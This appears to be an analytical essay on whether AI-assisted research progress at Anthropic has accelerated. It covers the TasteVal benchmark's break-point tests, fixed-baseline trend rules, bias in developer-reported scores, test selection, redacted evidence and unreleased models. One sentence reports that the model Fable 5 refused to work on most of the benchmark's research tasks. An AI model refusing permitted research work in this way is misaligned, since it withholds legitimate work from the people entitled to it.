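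TasteVal has eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a second model, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs them. This limits how much programming skill affects the result. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

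They scored the models in two ways:

- **The compute multiplier** measures how quickly a model reaches a given result. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.
- **The performance multiplier** measures how good the final result is, however much of the budget the model used. A simple starting solution counts as 0 and the expert's result as 1.

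To find out whether either trend had changed, Jaffe and Sherburn first drew a single straight line through the logarithms of the scores of 17 frontier models. Then they tried a break at each model's release date, as long as at least three models remained on each side, and fitted separate lines before and after it. For each date they calculated a Chow F-statistic, which in its standard form is

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(n − 4))

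where S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, and n is the number of models. A large F means that two lines fit much better than one, even allowing for their two extra parameters. The date with the largest F is the most likely break.

A search like this always finds a best date, even in data with no break, so ordinary significance tables would give too many false alarms. Jaffe and Sherburn corrected for this by resampling. They shuffled the real scores' deviations from the single line to create 3,000 artificial series with a constant trend, then ran the same search on each one. The p-value is the share of these series whose largest F was at least as large as the largest F in the real data.

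| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date with the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) | 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) for the whole period |
| Doubling time after the break | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) | – |

The evidence for a break in the compute multiplier is strong, and it points to a change of slope. The lines fitted before and after the break don't have to meet, so a one-time jump could appear as a gap between them, whereas in Anthropic's own fit any jump has to show up as a steeper slope. The intervals for the doubling times before and after the break also don't overlap. In most variations of the analysis, at least 91% of the resampled datasets showed a break, but the share fell to 82% without the two newest models.

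The date of the break is less certain. In 48% of the resamples it fell on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and in most of the others it fell at a nearby release. The most likely date is nearly four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and not long after October 2025, when METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic begins.

The performance multiplier's largest F-statistic falls on the same date, but the break is not significant (p = 0.12). The data are too noisy to show whether its pace changed.

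The two measures can also diverge because improvements become harder to find late in a research task. A slightly better method can then save many hours of computing while barely improving the final result. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier is 2.7 times Opus 4.8's (2.30 against 0.84), but its performance multiplier is only 13% higher (1.14 against 1.01). The compute multiplier matters more if computing power limits a laboratory's research, while the performance multiplier is probably the better guide if the laboratory needs results that no expert could reach.

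Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the compute multiplier with the ECI, a public index of general capability. Before the break, a model's compute multiplier doubled for every 15.7 points it gained on the ECI. Since then, it has doubled for every 4.6 points. At 14 points a year, the multiplier now doubles about three times a year instead of once. The ECI can therefore keep rising in a straight line while models get better at designing experiments much faster than before.

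This is a serious problem for Anthropic's use of a general index to rule out an acceleration in AI research, though TasteVal doesn't directly test the June claim. It includes neither Mythos Preview nor Mythos 5, and Jaffe and Sherburn left out Fable 5 because it refused to work on most of the tasks. Only six of the 17 models in the fit came out before GPT-5.2, so the estimate of the old pace is based on little data.

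The tasks are also easier than real research in some ways, because they have clear scores and quick feedback, and the model doesn't have to choose which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the compute multipliers of both models they tested fell by roughly half. The fall was similar for the older and the newer model, so there's no sign that progress is slower on messier tasks, though two models and four tasks are too few to be sure.

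### A fixed rule for each company

TasteVal's search can find a break at any date, but a safety threshold needs a rule that a company can't adjust after seeing the scores. Anterola and colleagues propose one. They would fit a trend line to each company's ECI scores over a fixed period and call its slope r₀. When the company releases a new frontier model, they would calculate its rate of improvement:

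r = (new score − earlier score) / (time between the two models)

The earlier model has to be a frontier model that the same company released at least three months before the new one, so that a small jump between two close releases doesn't look like a huge acceleration. The new model breaks the trend if r is at least five times r₀.

They applied the rule only to Mythos Preview, using scores read off Anthropic's chart. Their baseline was the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. They compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 because Opus 4.6 was too recent. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.5 by 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline. Using Opus 4.6 would have given a ratio of 3.29. Both ratios are well below five, so Mythos Preview did not break the trend under this rule.

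On the public scores, Fable 5's ratio is 1.4, much lower than 2.66. It gained 7.5 points on Opus 4.6 in 124 days, or 22.1 points a year, while the public baseline between the same two early models is 15.5 points a year. If the errors are independent, the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.2, which just includes a doubling. The ratio is lower partly because Mythos-class ability reached the public index only with Fable 5, two months after Anthropic's announcement, which spreads the same jump over a longer time.

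The threshold of five is the weakest part of the proposal. Anterola and colleagues treat it as equivalent to Anthropic's doubling because both can produce the same extra progress. A year at twice the usual pace brings 12 extra months of progress, and so do three months at five times the pace. But if a company's pace doubled and stayed there, the ratio would be about two at every release, and the company would gain an extra year of progress every year without ever reaching the threshold. To catch the acceleration that Anthropic's policy describes, the rule would need a lower threshold over a longer period.

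The argument for a fixed baseline is much stronger. If analysts keep updating the baseline with recent models, a gradual acceleration raises the baseline too, and no single model ever looks unusual. This could happen if a company gained 10 points in the first year and its pace then increased by 30% every year.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to the previous year | Ratio to the first year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
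| 1 | 10.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The pace in each year is never more than 1.3 times the pace in the year before, but by the fourth year it is more than double the pace in the first. A moving baseline would hide this acceleration for as long as it continued.

Anthropic's policy partly protects against this by comparing progress with the fastest rate the company has seen without significant help from AI, so progress that AI has sped up shouldn't enter the baseline. This works only if Anthropic can tell when AI's help became significant. A baseline taken from a fixed calendar period doesn't require that judgement.

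The trend must still be measured over the right period. Anterola and colleagues consider 2018 to 2024, which would give a more precise slope, and 2024 alone, which would give a somewhat higher one if progress had already sped up. On the public index, the choice of period could determine whether the industry is on trend today. The recent pace of 14 points a year is 1.75 times the 8 points a year before April 2024, close to a doubling, but it is the same as the pace since then.

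## Judging a claim built on one developer's results

Readers can't settle a claim about Anthropic's own trend with public measures, because most of the tests behind the claim, and some of the company's strongest models, are available only inside the company. For these, they depend on Anthropic's choices about what to test, which models to include and what to publish. Such choices can bias a score even if everyone involved is honest, but they bias the trend only if the bias changes over time.

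Suppose a developer always gives its models better tools than an outside tester would, and every score comes out 3 points too high. The gain from one model to the next is still correct, because both scores contain the same 3 points. In general,

measured slope = true slope + yearly change in the bias

A constant bias therefore leaves the slope and the slope ratio unchanged, but a growing bias doesn't. For example, an index might rise 13.6 points a year, with 10 points from real progress and 3.6 from growing exaggeration. If real progress doubles to 20 points a year and the exaggeration keeps growing at the same rate, the index rises 23.6 points a year. The slope ratio is then 1.7 instead of 2, so the exaggeration partly hides the doubling. If all 13.6 points were real and exaggeration started adding 3.6 points a year only at the breakpoint, the ratio would be 1.3 even though real progress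 hadn't accelerated.

### Developers' scores and independent re-runs

An outsider can measure one kind of bias directly by running the same test on the same model. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
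| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

(Epoch also included Mistral Large, but Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch used one from a third party. It was 2.7 points below Epoch's.)

The developers' scores are 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. However, its standard errors range from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to be about four to six points too high for the difference to be significant. If the errors are independent, the average difference has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, which is consistent with a modest exaggeration.

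Larger gaps do occur, even on this simple test. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* compares standard testing programs and shows that each one words the questions differently and that they allow different amounts of randomness in the model's answers. Testers have more to vary when the model uses tools. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* mentions that results for OpenAI's o1 on programming tests varied widely with the software around it.

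*Close, But How Close?* (2026), by Sam Donahue, a fellow in the AI safety research programme SPAR, found a larger bias in a broader comparison. It matched developers' scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark, giving 194 pairs. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the gap for any single score may be far from the average.

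I would treat the 5.0 figure as rough. In SPAR's *How We Built This*, Donahue presents a pair with a gap of only 0.2 points as typical of the average bias, which contradicts his headline result. His audit found 27 problems with the method, including a tendency to select reasoning models. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data. Still, both comparisons suggest slight exaggeration, and Donahue's larger figure is plausible if his set includes tests that depend more on the setup than GPQA Diamond does.

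A trend claim depends mainly on whether the gap has changed over time. Epoch's seven models all came out between January and August 2025, which is too short a period to show a change. Donahue compared American with Chinese developers and found no significant difference in their bias (p = 0.29), but comparing older with newer models would be more useful here.

Even if reported scores exceed true scores by a constant number of percentage points, the resulting bias on an index can grow as scores approach 100%. On a test with a slope of 0.1 on Epoch's scale, reporting 55% instead of a true 50% adds 2.0 points to the estimated capability. Reporting 95% instead of a true 90% adds 7.5 points, which is more than six months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. An index limits this problem if it gives little weight to nearly saturated tests and keeps adding harder ones.

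Developers also revise their own scores. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had changed some of GPT-6 Astra's results after first posting them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. That much variation is ordinary, but a developer that runs an evaluation several times can choose to report the highest score.

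Comparisons between companies have a further weakness, which is that developers often copy their rivals' scores from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores in 22 cases and had rerun the rival models under one setup in only eight. Anthropic likewise takes most of its figures for other developers' models from their own publications or public leaderboards. A claim to lead the industry can therefore rest on scores with several biases, whereas a claim about one company's trend at least compares scores that company produced.

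### Choosing the tests

Re-running a test can't show whether the developer chose the right tests. Anthropic calls this choice the greatest uncertainty in its index, and leaving out even a few tests can change the score considerably. Suppose a model's apparent capability varies between tests with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the index is a plain average of 50 tests. Dropping the five tests on which the model looks weakest raises its score by about 2 points, nearly the whole gain that Anthropic reported from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. But a team could inflate its score unintentionally by looking harder for faults in tests that gave disappointing results.

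CoBench, Anthropic's test of diagnosing real engineering faults, shows how the choice of problems can favour some models over others. According to thezvi, Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This makes sense if the aim is to leave room for improvement, but it puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. For example, two equally good models might each solve 60 of 100 problems, with 50 in common. Removing every problem the older model solved would leave 40, of which the older model would solve none and the newer one 10.

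The real filter must have been much milder, since Mythos Preview still scored 54.8%. But the filter may account for part of Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview, so the forecast that a model would reach 85% around August 2027 may be too early. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, at 50.3%, and that result is harder to explain away because the filter should have favoured Mythos 5.

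A developer can influence outside tests too. The Decoder notes that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard math problems. Readers would want to know that before they treat a result as independent, even though funding a test isn't the same as training on it.

### Training for the test

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks like Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, where Mythos 5.1 did so well in September. An independent re-run can't detect this, because the model will do just as well when someone else gives it the same test. Donahue lists this as a limit of his own comparison.

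To find out whether Mythos 5.1 learned the skill behind the speedrun or only the test itself, an evaluator would need a new test of the same skill that no developer had seen. If the model's lead disappeared on the new test, it had learned only the original one. Mythos 5.1 was below expert level on METR's two other tasks, but those measure research judgement, a different skill, so they can't show what it learned from the speedrun.

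Training of this kind would usually make recent progress look too fast, because the newest models get the most of it. That would count against an on-trend finding, so Anthropic has little reason to do it to support its safety case. It does have commercial reasons. Speeding up training is also real research work, so a model trained to do well on speedruns may be more useful to Anthropic's researchers even if it is no better at anything else.

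### Evidence that readers can't see

When Anthropic concluded in September that AI progress had not accelerated dramatically, it relied partly on internal measures, many of which it had redacted from the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report. Readers learn only that these measures "do not show a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". They can't tell how close the measures came to 2×, or whether they conflicted. Anthropic also acknowledged that the indicators lag, so a very recent acceleration would be hard to see even with full access.

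When METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier February report, it saw unpublished evidence: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, some results of the company's internal monitoring for acceleration, an internal review of the report, and details of the staff survey. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it. An outsider who read only the public version would have had to take the conclusion partly on trust.

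Anthropic says in another of its risk reports that it redacts text if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Technical staff and some outside reviewers can see the full text, and Anthropic asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Redaction on these grounds is reasonable but can still skew what the public sees. The more AI speeds up a company's research, the more its rivals would like to know how, so the most worrying evidence is also the most likely to be commercially sensitive. METR later found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

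Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

### Models that stay off the chart

Besides Model 2, Anthropic described another unreleased model, Model 1, in the August report. It was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even internally. Anthropic trains many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

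Leaving out a failed experiment does no harm, because it wouldn't have advanced the frontier. Model 2 did advance it, but adding it to the September chart would hardly have changed the slope. The report covers events up to 15 July, 36 days after the release of Mythos 5. At the old pace, the index would have risen 1.3 points in that time, and Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. If staff had been using Mythos 5 for some weeks before its release, the gain took longer and the pace was slower. So Anthropic wasn't hiding an acceleration on the index by omitting Model 2. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 on CoBench looks more like an acceleration, but Anthropic has no long trend line to compare it with.

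By the autumn, leaving out unreleased models mattered more, and accounted for the difference between Anthropic's slope ratio of 1.7 and METR's 1.9.

In general, unreleased models distort a trend when the developer holds its best models back for longer and longer. Like a constant bias, a constant delay leaves the slope intact. If the delay grows,

slope on the chart = true slope × (1 − growth of the delay)

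where the growth is in months of delay per month. Suppose that a company's pace doubles, and over the next year its delay grows from zero to six months, a growth rate of 0.5. At the end of the year, its newest public model comes from the middle of the year. By then the company had made six months of progress at double speed, so the chart shows exactly twelve months of ordinary progress and the doubling is invisible. A company could get into this position for good reasons, for example because each model needed more safety work than the last.

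### What a developer gains from each answer

A developer has reason to want a high score, because a leading model attracts customers, investors and staff. It also has reason to want an unremarkable one, because a model that breaks the trend may cross a safety threshold, which commits Anthropic to expensive work on security and monitoring and may bring in regulators. The June claim that Mythos 5 leads but is still on trend serves both interests.

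The two incentives partly check each other, because a company that inflates its index score to look impressive also makes an acceleration look more likely. But a noisy score can easily satisfy both. In June, Mythos 5 had to gain more than 0 points on Mythos Preview to count as a new frontier model, and less than the 4.7 points that a doubled pace would have produced to count as on trend. If the gain has a standard error of 2.7 points, it would land in this range about 62% of the time at the old pace and about 46% at double that pace. So even if the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have had almost an even chance of being able to make the same claim in good faith.

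A company can also change the risk threshold instead of the score. thezvi notes that Anthropic has reworded its thresholds to make them more specific. He expects Anthropic to modify or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the company to act on a model that seems dangerous, even if it stays below the threshold. If he is right, readers should check for changes in the thresholds' wording as carefully as for changes in the trend.

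In April, Anthropic introduced its index in the same system card that showed the index bending upwards, and it acknowledged the bend. The company could have left the index out, and outsiders would have had no way to notice. Publishing it is strong evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic publishes only reassuring scores.

However, Anthropic had less to lose by admitting the bend than it might seem. It was also presenting Mythos Preview as a "striking leap", so a jump on the chart supported its claim to lead. It could also attribute the jump to human researchers, using interviews whose details it kept private. So we can't tell from the April card how Anthropic would report a bend that it couldn't explain in a reassuring way.

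November is a better test. Anthropic then reported a change of slope and declared its own threshold met, the opposite of what we would expect from the safety incentive. But it made the declaration in a filing for investors, where leaving out a known risk can have legal consequences. I think false scores are a minor worry with Anthropic, and that unpublished evidence and favourable readings of ambiguous scores are more serious ones.

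### Questions for any trend claim

A reader can test a claim like the one about Mythos 5 by asking these six questions in order. A poor answer to an early one makes the later ones hardly worth asking.

1. Whose frontier does the claim concern? In June, it was Anthropic's own. To check the claim, an outsider needs the score and the date of first internal use of every model that beat the company's previous best, whether or not the company released it.
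2. Which line is the model on? Mythos 5 was on the old trend line only after Anthropic had raised the line to pass through Mythos Preview. The developer should give the distance from the original line too, and do so in the summary, since many people read nothing else.
3. When did the developer fix the line? Anthropic could settle on the raised line only once it knew Mythos Preview's score. A developer can avoid suspicion by publishing its baseline, its breakpoint and its rule for what counts as a frontier model before it tests the next model.
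4. How many models support the claim? Eight models determined the old slope, but Mythos 5 alone had to show what happened after the jump. Outsiders need all the scores from a single fit.
5. What size of acceleration could the test have detected? With a standard error of 2.7 points, Mythos 5 would have had to gain about 7.6 points to differ significantly from the old pace. The test therefore had only an even chance of detecting a pace 3.3 times as fast. To calculate this properly, an outsider needs the error of the gain between the two models, which their separate error bars don't provide.
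6. Who can check the answers? METR could check some of them in June, and the public could check very few.

Anthropic could improve the last answer without publishing any test questions. It could release a table of all its models' scores, with a code in place of each benchmark's name, and show each benchmark's broad category and which benchmarks belong to the same family. Anyone could then refit the index, move the breakpoint or drop all the programming tests. To show that it hadn't left out unwelcome results, Anthropic would also have to list every test it had run and give a reason for each exclusion. That list would explain why METR received scores on 212 benchmarks in September when Mythos 5.1's index score rests on only 46.

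A table of scores still wouldn't show whether Anthropic had run the tests fairly. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run all the benchmarks that developers cite when they release a model. Developers could also give these organisations their internal tests, which would stay private but could then be used on other companies' models. Such an organisation should not depend on any single funder, and AI companies should have no seats on its board.

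Published scores could carry a label saying who produced them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a scheme that marks a score as "first-party-only" if every report of it comes from the model's developer. A second label is meant to show whether anyone else has reported the score, but its formula only counts reports. It should count organisations, because if Anthropic printed the same index score in two system cards, the score could otherwise count as confirmed by several parties.
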